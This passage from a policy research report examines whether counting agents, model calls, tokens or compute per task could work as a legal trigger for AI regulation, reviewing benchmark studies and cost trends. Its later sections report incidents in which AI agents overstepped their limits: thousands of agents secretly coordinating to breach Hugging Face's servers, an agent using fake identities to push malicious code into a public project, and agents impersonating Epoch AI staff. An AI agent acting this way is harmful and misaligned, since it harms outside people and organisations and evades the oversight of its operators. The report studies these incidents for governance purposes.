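where B is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at B = 0.17, which they translate into a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, more agents tend to hurt. However, the confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second were exact, the effect could reach zero anywhere from B = −0.31 to B = 0.66. The second coefficient also loses statistical significance once the test allows for the fact that results from one benchmark tend to resemble each other. The 45% figure fitted 94% of 16 later combinations of model and benchmark, so it may be a useful rule of thumb, but it is too uncertain for a legal threshold.

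When the task was similar to those already tested, the equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. It was much less accurate for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For web research, it predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three, with 56% success. The hybrid teams reached only 39% to 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team did best with each model. Regulators mostly need predictions for new models, where this method has been least accurate.

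The newer models also provide some evidence for counting agents. A single Gemini 3.0 Flash agent solved 34% of the web research tasks and a centralized team solved 48%, slightly more than the 45% solved by a single GPT-5.2 agent. If a team can outperform a stronger model, there is less reason to share Erben and colleagues' doubt that an ensemble could gain high-impact capabilities. However, with only about 100 tasks, the three-point difference could easily be chance.

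### Earlier results in favour of more agents

In *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), the Tencent study, performance rose with the number of voters. Its "agents" were only model calls that never communicated, unlike the teams Kim and colleagues built. Under a law that used the study's definition, 40 votes on a multiple-choice question would count as 40 agents. None would count if the law required agents to choose actions and use tools.

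The effect of team size also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues note that on tests with a single answer and no environment to act in, accuracy tends to rise with team size, reaching 89% with five agents on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Voting can cancel mistakes on such tests, but in a long task one agent can build on another's mistake.

In Mixture-of-Agents, another design from 2024, several calls answer the question, and later calls read those answers and combine them into a new one. The models communicate, but the design also uses more calls, so comparing it with a single answer can't show whether the communication or the extra calls produced a gain.

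Anthropic's June 2025 account of its multi-agent research system favours teams of agents, but *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) summarises it as attributing much of the apparent advantage of such systems to additional computation. Kim and colleagues cite the same account for a 15-fold increase in token use. If the additional computation does explain much of the advantage, a threshold on tokens would detect most of what made the system stronger, and counting agents would add little.

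### One agent against many at equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested this explanation directly. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same maximum number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before its final answer. The single agent could spend the whole amount in one call, while the teams had to divide it. The questions required several linked facts, such as finding a person and then the birthplace of that person's employer. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, accuracy was:

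| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Agents in sequence | Debate | Best of several answers, chosen by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens was too small for useful reasoning by either the single agent or the teams. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over most teams nearly disappeared at large budgets. The budgets were upper limits, and the single agent used fewer thinking tokens than the teams, so if anything the comparison gave the teams an advantage.

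One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a budget of 5,000 tokens, where debate answered 47.0% of the harder questions and a single agent answered 41.9%. Part of that gap came from how the single agent used its budget. When Tran and Kiela told it to consider several interpretations before answering, it reached 45.5%.

They explain the general result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

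I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages made from a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text itself, and they may lose some. The theorem assumes an ideal reader, however, and real models overlook things in long or confusing texts. To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the text with random ones, and a sequence of agents then did better than one agent. Teams may therefore be useful when the material would confuse a single agent. The experiment did not include tools, so it says little about software repair or cyberattacks.

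*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, reviewed nine published studies and found that many apparent gains from teams of agents depended on a weak comparison. In 123 cases, a team had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of those, the team no longer led when compared with a vote or another way of combining several separate answers. Against such baselines, or ones with matched resources, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies set out to test claims about teams sceptically, so this average doesn't describe the whole field.

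One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, separates the effect of extra answers from the effect of discussion. On average over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a majority vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time. When the five agents then debated, the figure fell to 71.5%. The gain came from asking five times, and the additional calls for the debate removed part of it. Comparing only the single-answer and debate figures would wrongly suggest that debate helped.

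Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran his own experiment with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Five agents debated for three rounds, which takes 15 calls. Because later calls also contain other agents' messages, the debate used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. He gives the general conversion as

equivalent answers = KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r,

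where K is the number of agents, T the number of rounds, and r the share of tokens in an ordinary call that the model writes itself. For five agents and three rounds, this is 15 + 40r, so the measured total corresponds to an r of about 0.19. If the model wrote long answers to short questions, r would be closer to 1 and the same 15 calls could cost as much as 50 separate answers. Neither the number of agents nor the number of calls would change.

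The debate scored 56.7%, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap was clearer for a two-layer version of Mixture-of-Agents, which scored 7.2 points below votes that used the same number of tokens. These results come from one small model, so they don't establish how the methods work with the strongest models.

### When agents hold different information

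The theorem supports using a single agent less strongly when no agent can see all the information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this case with a puzzle in which five agents had to choose among four candidates. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong candidate, and each agent also held part of the evidence for the right one. Debate succeeded 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among agents that never communicated, which used almost the same number of tokens.

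Communication improved the team's accuracy over voting, but the team still did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Debate in which the agents read messages about other puzzles scored 24.8%, so the content of the messages may not explain the gain. Whether one agent saw all the evidence mattered far more than the number of agents. A single agent that saw all of it was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the debate used.

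A group of agents could have an advantage if its members worked inside different organisations or held different access rights, since no single agent could then read everything. That advantage would come from access, so a regulator could ask about access without counting agents.

### One model in two scaffolds

The arrangement around a single agent can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other scaffold uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The weights were the same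 in both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider's context management | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
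| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Every run with the provider's features cost less than every standard run and scored at least 34 percentage points higher. A trigger at $25,000 for the whole benchmark would have applied to all six weaker systems and none of the stronger ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off in the provider's scaffold than with maximum reasoning in the standard one.

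ARC Prize also compared the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that both scaffolds solved, and the provider's scaffold used 49% fewer tokens on those too. The higher token use in the standard runs therefore isn't due only to failed games, which may run longer. A model that can return to its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work it out again. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so the gap could be smaller on open-ended work.

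The number of tool invocations would be an equally poor guide. An action in a game resembles a tool invocation, and ARC Prize treats using few actions as a sign of ability. With the provider's features and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. A threshold on actions would be more likely to apply to a player still guessing at the rules than to one who had worked them out.

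### What a count of agents adds to total compute

Kim and colleagues also varied team size from one to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents, and its performance fell beyond that. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralized teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralized teams gained little beyond five. The best team size thus depended on both the model and how the team was organized. A threshold of eight agents would have applied to Flash only after its performance had begun to decline.

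Agents also differ in strength. Kim and colleagues tested six decentralized teams that mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company. Accuracy on web research ranged from 37% to 56% across the teams, even though each had three agents. Total operations would at least reflect the extra computation a larger model does per token.

An agent count is also easy to reduce. One agent can do in sequence the jobs that an orchestrator would give to three helpers, and Tran and Kiela's results suggest that this reduces accuracy little or not at all on many reasoning tasks. An operator could therefore stay under a limit on agents without using less compute.

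Speed is one advantage of a team that total compute doesn't measure. Three agents can search three sources at the same time, so they may finish sooner than one agent with the same token budget. This could matter in a cyberattack, where defenders need time to respond. A regulator concerned about speed could count the agents running at once, but tokens processed per hour would measure speed more directly and would include a single fast agent.

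Once total compute is known, the number of agents therefore helps very little in estimating capability, and total compute is itself an unreliable proxy when the scaffold changes. The experiments behind this judgement used teams of at most nine agents, so it may not hold for the far larger groups in some real incidents.

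## What records of released models and systems in use show

The experiments above changed one thing at a time, usually for a handful of models, but a law would apply to hundreds of models from many companies, doing many kinds of work. Published test results cover far more models, and reports on incidents and large projects describe what agents did outside controlled experiments. In the test results, higher spending on inference tends to go with higher scores, but the cost of reaching any given score has fallen quickly. The incidents involve both single agents and hundreds of agents working together, and harmless projects can also be very large.

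### Scores, tokens and training compute

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla analysed published test results in August 2026, during a fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team. He took scores and output-token totals from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. His main comparisons used four tests: GPQA Diamond (science questions at PhD level), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long texts. For each test, he sorted the runs into eight bands by output tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He repeated this for models with different amounts of training compute and models released in different half-years.

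In every release period, scores rose with token use and then levelled off. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not have the highest score. A trigger set high enough to catch only that run would usually have missed the best performer. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests their scores also kept rising up to larger token totals. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend over time.

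These plateaus are weaker evidence than a plateau in an experiment, because each band contains different models. If weaker models tend to write more, the scores in the highest band will be low even if every model in it gained from its extra tokens. Scores also have to level off on a test where the best ones are close to 100%. When McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget of the same models, all six were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget.

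Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla estimated how much inference could make up for less training by comparing models at a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond. Those trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 output tokens to reach it, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders. Both factors fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 10 to 100 times for most language tasks.

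That range refers to compute, but these figures are in tokens. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so each token takes fewer operations. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule of thumb that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. By that rule, a tenfold cut in training compute makes the model about 3.2 times smaller, and 14 times as many tokens take only about 4.5 times as many operations. A trigger at one million tokens would apply to the models with less training and not to the others, though both groups reach the same score. The gap between the two groups would be much smaller if the trigger counted operations.

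### Two models released on the same day

Differences between companies and release dates complicate these comparisons. Ruiloba Portilla avoided some of these differences by comparing two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget.

The two models are much closer in size when in use, because both are mixture-of-experts models. The smaller has 3.6 billion active parameters and the larger 5.1 billion, so the larger needs only 1.4 times as many operations per token. A threshold on operations per task would hardly distinguish between them. The limit of 10²⁴ training operations in MIRI's draft treaty could separate them, since Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.5 × 10²³ operations for the smaller model and 4.9 × 10²⁴ for the larger.

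Extra tokens also helped the two models by different amounts. For each model and test, Ruiloba Portilla calculated

slope = gain in score ÷ increase in log₁₀(tokens),

using the runs at low and high reasoning effort. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model's slope was 5.15 times the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer service, the smaller model gained more per token. He suggests that larger models make better use of extra tokens on harder tasks, although the match with difficulty is only rough. Each slope rests on two points, so it cannot reveal a plateau or rule out chance.

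His larger data set also has limits. Most developers of closed models don't disclose training compute, so it has to be estimated, and the error is large enough to change the exchange rate between training and inference compute. Few runs remained in each group when he divided them by training compute, tokens and release date together. The tests are weighted towards science and mathematics questions with answers that are easy to check. He also left out repeated sampling, which in theory should produce some of the largest gains from extra calls. His data can therefore support a claim of diminishing returns for longer answers but not for extra calls.

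### Spending as a predictor of scores

A better proxy than tokens may be the cost of a run, since larger models usually charge more per token. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a test by the lowest price available at the time. They then measured how much of the variation in scores they could explain with the date alone, and how much with the date and the cost together:

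| Test | Data points | Explained by date | Explained by date and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 138 | 29% | 74% |
| Practice papers for the AIME mathematics competition | 109 | 34% | 75% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21 | 13% | 27% |

These results are the best support in the records for a threshold on compute per task. On two of the tests, cost and date together explain about three quarters of the variation. However, part of the correlation may come from pricing, because companies can charge more for a better model even if it uses no more compute. And among the seven models that set a record on GPQA Diamond, date alone explains 97% of the variation, and adding cost makes no difference. Seven models is a very small sample, but record-setting models concern regulators most.

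A fixed threshold would also not account for the date, which the regression uses along with the cost to make this prediction. A given cost corresponds to a much higher score in a later year.

### The falling cost of a given result

Researchers can see how quickly a threshold goes out of date by choosing a result and tracking its cost over time. METR (2026) defines this cost as the lowest expenditure at which a model reaches a chosen score. The cost is undefined for a model that can't reach the score on any budget. A trend can therefore start only when a model first achieves the result, and it can't be used to estimate the compute needed for something no model has yet done.

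Researchers have measured the trend in several ways. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that matched an earlier model's score. Ruiloba Portilla and Gundlach and colleagues calculated the price of whole test runs, which also reflects how many tokens each model used. Emberson and Roodman, in a 2026 report for Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 list prices to estimate how the price of a model with a given measured capability changed across the market.

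| Estimate | What the researchers priced | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens, at fixed scores on six tests | 9 to 900 times |
| MIRI (Ruiloba Portilla) | A full run of Artificial Analysis's general index, at fixed scores | 73 times (median) |
| Emberson and Roodman, as reported by Zhu | The cheapest way to reach a given level of performance | about 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full run of one test, allowing for differences in score | 5 to 10 times |
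| Zhu | Tokens, across models on the market | 1.7 times |

The largest figure is more than 500 times the smallest. Some of that gap comes from differences between tests and periods, but Ruiloba Portilla's data show that such estimates can also depend heavily on the averaging method and on a single score level. He followed the cheapest model above each of several scores on the index, fitted a trend for each score and took the median. When he instead averaged the trends, giving more weight to those with smaller errors, the yearly fall was a factor of about 32,000. Most of this came from one score level, because its trend began with OpenAI's o1, which had a high price per token and used many tokens. Without that level, the weighted average was a factor of 27.

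Gundlach and colleagues give narrower estimates for April 2024 to November 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on the mathematics papers (5.3 to 25.9). The SWE-bench Verified estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes both a rise in price and a 32-fold fall. These figures cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Prices fell more slowly across all models on the market.

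The price also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. It fell by a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest group of GPQA Diamond scores and by a factor of 31 a year in the highest. If the price of dangerous abilities follows the same pattern, a threshold would go out of date fastest for the most demanding abilities, which are presumably the ones a regulator most wants to cover.

### Prices per completed task

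A lower price per token does not necessarily make a task cheaper, because newer models may use more tokens to complete it. Zhu estimates that the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The first version of the paper also reported a result per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in the November 2026 revision.

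The revised estimates per task are a rise of about 36% a year by one method, a rise of 120% by a second, and a fall of 38% by a third. All three intervals include no change. Artificial Analysis had measured the number of tokens each model used only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same number to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. Zhu's work therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the large falls that others found for whole tasks.

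Zhu's price index fell unevenly. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. A legal threshold that dropped by the same percentage each year could be too high the day after a major release and too low during a half-year when prices do not fall.

### Why price is not compute

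The price of a result depends on more than the number of operations:

price of a result = operations × cost per operation × markup.

Cheaper chips reduce the cost per operation, and competition reduces the markup, but neither makes a threshold in operations out of date.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better models and software. They used open-weight models, which any company can host, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on the mathematics papers. They divided these factors by 1.43 to allow for cheaper hardware, which left 3.2 and 3.3. They conclude that these improvements reduced the operations needed for a given result about threefold a year.

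The figure of three is uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on the mathematics papers. Including all the open-weight models, rather than only those on the price frontier, gave an adjusted figure of 0.85 for GPQA Diamond, meaning no fall. AISI found that newer models needed about 60% fewer output tokens for the same cyber tasks, a 2.5-fold fall in a year, which is close to three. But AISI counted tokens, which can change at a different rate from operations.

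Two trends have also tended to reduce operations per token. Epoch AI, in its reply to Ord, points out that better training lets smaller models match larger, older ones, so each forward pass takes less compute. It also objects that Ord compared only models that were state of the art at release, which leaves out how much less compute the same ability later needs. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have become smaller relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. The ratio was multiplied by 0.58 each year, which halves it roughly every 15 months. A given amount of training compute therefore now tends to produce a model that needs fewer operations per token.

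### A threshold two years later

Suppose that a certain harmful result takes 10¹⁹ operations today, as many as the software repair job described at the start, and that a law sets its threshold there. If the operations needed fall by a factor f each year, the threshold is too high by a factor of fᵗ after t years:

| Yearly fall in operations | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Threshold too high after two years by | Time until it is twice too high |
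|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 6 times | 9 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 9 times | 8 months |
| 5 times | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 25 times | 5 months |
| 10 times | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 100 times | 4 months |

The last two rows assume that compute falls as fast as Gundlach and colleagues found for price, which probably overstates the fall. Even if compute fell only threefold a year, someone could get the same result two years later with a ninth of the compute specified in the law. Erben and colleagues suggested reviewing training thresholds twice a year. Reviewing a compute-per-task threshold that often would keep it within a factor of two of the compute needed only if that compute fell no more than fourfold a year.

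Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but the law would then cover more ordinary work. If they lowered it a hundredfold, to 10¹⁷ operations, the repair job would use 100 times the threshold for as long as companies kept using that much compute on it, and they may use more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. If operations also rose threefold a year, a job that takes a tenth of the threshold today would cross it in about two years with no change in the law.

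According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their capacity for ordinary arithmetic grew 2.6 times. Running agents also depends on memory and communication between chips, so a count of operations leaves out part of what limits agents. With that much new capacity, a fixed threshold would probably cover many more jobs each year, most of them harmless.

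### Large projects

In one well-documented large project, Bun's developer, Jarred Sumner, used copies of Anthropic's model Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in another programming language. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes 64 agents working in parallel, in four groups of 16. They rewrote 535,496 lines of code in about two days, or roughly 8,400 lines per agent. Fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped the new version from compiling took about 12 more hours.

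Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the translated code inside Anthropic's coding program and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. A trigger at ten or even 50 agents would have applied to this project, although it only translated an existing program into another programming language.

Many of the calls in the project were used to check the work. Each change went through two reviews for faults before the agents committed it. Under a limit on calls or agents, these reviews would be easy to cut, because removing them immediately lowers the count and the code may still appear to work. A count threshold could therefore encourage companies to drop checks that make a system safer.

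Investigations can also require large amounts of inference. After the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, OpenAI gave outside investigators unusually high rate limits so that they could analyse a very large volume of agent records quickly. Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts on the Erdős problems were also harmless, and they cost more than $220,000 in total. Ranked by cost, they would be far above most commercial use.

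### The Hugging Face breach

The breach involved the largest group of agents in any of these incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what OpenAI's agents did between 7 and 13 July 2026. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of cyber abilities. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in an attack that gained access to Hugging Face's servers.

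OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and give each its own task. The intended number of agents per task was therefore one, and a trigger based on that number would have missed the group. A trigger based on all the agents a company launched at once would have applied from the start of the test on 8 July, three days before most of the attack, but it would also have applied to any other test of that size. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, so at most 3.5% of them joined the attack.

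The size of the group seems to have mattered. Agents reached several milestones that the investigators thought a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Some agents gave up the chance to succeed at their own task to get information for the others. The experiments with small teams showed no sign of this. However, nobody has repeated the attack with one agent and the same total compute, which would directly test the effect of group size.

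Communication between agents was at least as important as their number. When the attack grew on 11 July, 533 agents were active on the shared message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. An operator could have discovered that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages without limiting how many it ran. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that used the board, so they can't say how often agents without access to it attempted something similar.

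### Incidents with one agent or a few

AISI had an incident of its own later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Most were part of a single sustained attempt by one agent to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent used fake identities to seek approval for the code, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

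The choice of model made more difference than the number of runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Neither a count of agents nor a count of tokens would have distinguished the ten runs from the rest. An agent count would have put all these runs in the same class, and all of them might have exceeded a token threshold, since heavy token use is normal in AISI's harder cyber exercises. AISI names other causes, including open internet access, a very hard task and, in some runs, faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope.

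Another evaluation company had a similar problem when its engineers invented a company name for a simulated target without noticing that it matched a real internet domain. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model tried to gain access to the real domain. The set-up error that caused this would have been just as serious if the company had run the test only once.

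In October 2026, agents in a third-party evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff in three events. They accessed no private data. Such incidents can matter a great deal to the organisation affected even when few agents take part, because one agent with internet access can reach a real person or server.

### Counts against harm

The cases fit into a table if "high" means dozens or more agents working on connected tasks, or very large spending, and "low" means one agent or a few. The harmful column includes failed attempts.

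| | Unsanctioned action against outsiders | No such action reported |
|---|---|---|
| High count | Hugging Face breach: about 1,200 communicating agents, some 700 in the attack | Bun: 64 agents at once; attempts on the Erdős problems: more than $220,000 |
| Low count | AISI: ten runs, with most actions by one agent; Irregular: a handful of runs against a real domain | The other 112 runs in AISI's exercise; the vast majority of Irregular's runs |

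All four cells have entries, so the count alone cannot distinguish harmful use from ordinary use. If the law counted agents per assigned task, the largest incident, the Hugging Face breach, would move to the bottom row, and the only remaining high-count cases would be harmless.

The table can't show how often a count would be wrong. To calculate a false alarm rate, a regulator would need to know how many harmless jobs there are and how many of them exceed the threshold. A miss rate would require the number of harmful jobs below the threshold, including those that nobody noticed. Public reports don't supply these numbers, because people write about large projects that succeed and incidents that alarm them, while millions of ordinary jobs leave no public record.

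How useful a trigger is depends heavily on the share of jobs that are harmful. Suppose operators run ten million agent jobs, and a threshold flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. If one job in 10,000 is harmful, the trigger flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful jobs and about 100,000 harmless ones. If one job in a million is harmful, it flags nine harmful jobs and still about 100,000 harmless ones. An inspector would then have to examine about 11,000 flagged jobs for each harmful one found, compared with about 112 in the first example. The 90% and 1% rates are also invented, because no published record gives a basis for either.

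Even AISI's exercise, which has a known number of runs, can't provide a general incident rate. Incidents occurred in ten of the 122 runs (8%), but this was a single exercise with developers' safety filters switched off and open internet access. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. The other five models had no incidents in their 44 runs, but that doesn't establish that they are safe. If those runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

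Outsiders would need access they rarely get in order to calculate better rates. According to The Decoder, METR has asked that independent investigators be allowed to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and search training data for similar events. To test whether a count would work as a trigger, investigators would also need the numbers of calls, agents and tokens in a random sample of runs where nothing went wrong.

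## Whether calls and compute can be measured reliably

Companies that sell access to models already count many of the things an investigator would ask for, because they charge for them. Each response comes with a record of the tokens the model read and wrote. Anthropic's record separately lists tokens stored in a cache, read back from it and used for thinking. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found usage records at all four providers it examined: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. For billing, buyer and seller only have to accept the count, but a law needs a count that means the same thing at every company and stays reliable when someone has a reason to misstate it.

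### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. He compared research papers with the four providers' documentation as it stood in May 2026 and rated each mechanism on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Token accounting, separate accounting for cached and reasoning tokens, rate limits |
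| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 | Logs of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handled a request |
| Requires R&D | Key components are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a stated model produced an answer |
| Speculative | Only an academic concept exists | 1 | Energy use per request |

"Currently deployable" means that the technology is on the market, which is a lower standard than being reliable enough for a regulator. Ansari expects that providers could soon comply with a legal duty to keep token-accounting records. In his summary, he says that token accounting meters compute as well as tokens, but none of the usage fields he lists records the number of operations.

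Providers also count requests and tokens to enforce rate limits, which cap how fast a customer can use a model. Anthropic allows customers on its first tier 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and those on its fourth tier 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. OpenAI sets limits for each organisation and model, in units such as requests and tokens per minute and per day.

The coding job described earlier, with 400 calls and about 50 million tokens, would take at least eight minutes at the first-tier request limit. At the token limit, it would take about 28 hours if every re-read token counted, or 33 minutes if only the million distinct tokens did. But a rate limit restricts speed, and a customer on the same tier could still send 72,000 requests in a day. A trigger on compute per task would need a running total for each task, which none of these limits provides.

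The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step stricter on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they did not. Ansari searched the providers' documentation by keyword and did not read it in full (Amazon's guide alone has about 4,800 pages). The ratings also cover only large commercial services. These weaknesses matter little for the claim that usage records exist, since the providers publish the record formats, but more for his judgements about how well each mechanism would resist abuse.

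For those judgements, he considered four roles (developer, deployer, user, and someone who retrains a model) at three levels of resources. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources. None was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources, and 17, including token accounting, were inadequate. Such a deployer can run models on its own machines, away from the platform that does the counting. Ansari concludes that the readiness he found holds only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Nobody re-rated this part, but the reasoning doesn't depend on exact scores.

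### One job, recorded as 1, 64 or 640 calls

Suppose a customer sends a difficult problem to an online service. The service launches 64 agents that each attempt it separately, and each agent makes ten requests to a model. Software then picks the best answer and returns it to the customer. The number of calls depends on where someone counts them:

| Where the count takes place | What counts as one call | Calls |
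|---|---|---|
| Between the customer and the service | A problem sent and an answer returned | 1 |
| Inside the scaffold | One agent's complete attempt | 64 |
| Between the scaffold and the model | One request to the model and its response | 640 |

If each request adds 2,500 tokens to an agent's conversation, the job involves 8.8 million tokens no matter how the law defines a call. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing them takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations before any saving from caching. But a trigger at 100 calls would apply only if the law counted each request to the model as a call.

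A law could specify that boundary, but outsiders might still be unable to see the number of calls. If the service buys access from a separate model company, that company's records contain 640 requests. If one company runs both the service and the model, the 640 requests are internal traffic and the customer sees a single exchange. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that providers of agent services could inflate the number of hidden calls they bill for, and argues for audits of these operations. Some interfaces also return several alternative answers to one request, so even a count of requests to the model can leave out answers generated in parallel.

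### Agents and tool invocations

Usage records list requests without identifying the agents behind them. For example, 640 requests could come from 64 agents making ten each or from one agent making all 640. It is also unclear what counts as one agent. An agent may reach the length limit of its conversation, write a page of notes and hand them to a fresh copy of the same model, which continues the work. An engineer could reasonably count that as one agent or two.

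A provider can count agents more easily when it runs them itself. Anthropic sets separate rate limits for agents it hosts, and Google publishes quotas for its agent service. Customers who run their own scaffolds would have to report the number of agents themselves, using whatever definition the law gave.

Tool calls are easier to count, because the model's response contains a structured request that the provider can see. Google also attaches a cryptographic signature to these requests so that it can detect whether anyone has altered them before the next model call, but an outsider can't use the signature to verify where a request came from. The tool itself often runs on the customer's computer, where the provider can't observe it. A single tool call might list the files in a folder, or it might start a program that runs all night and contacts a second model.

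### Hidden reasoning and expiring caches

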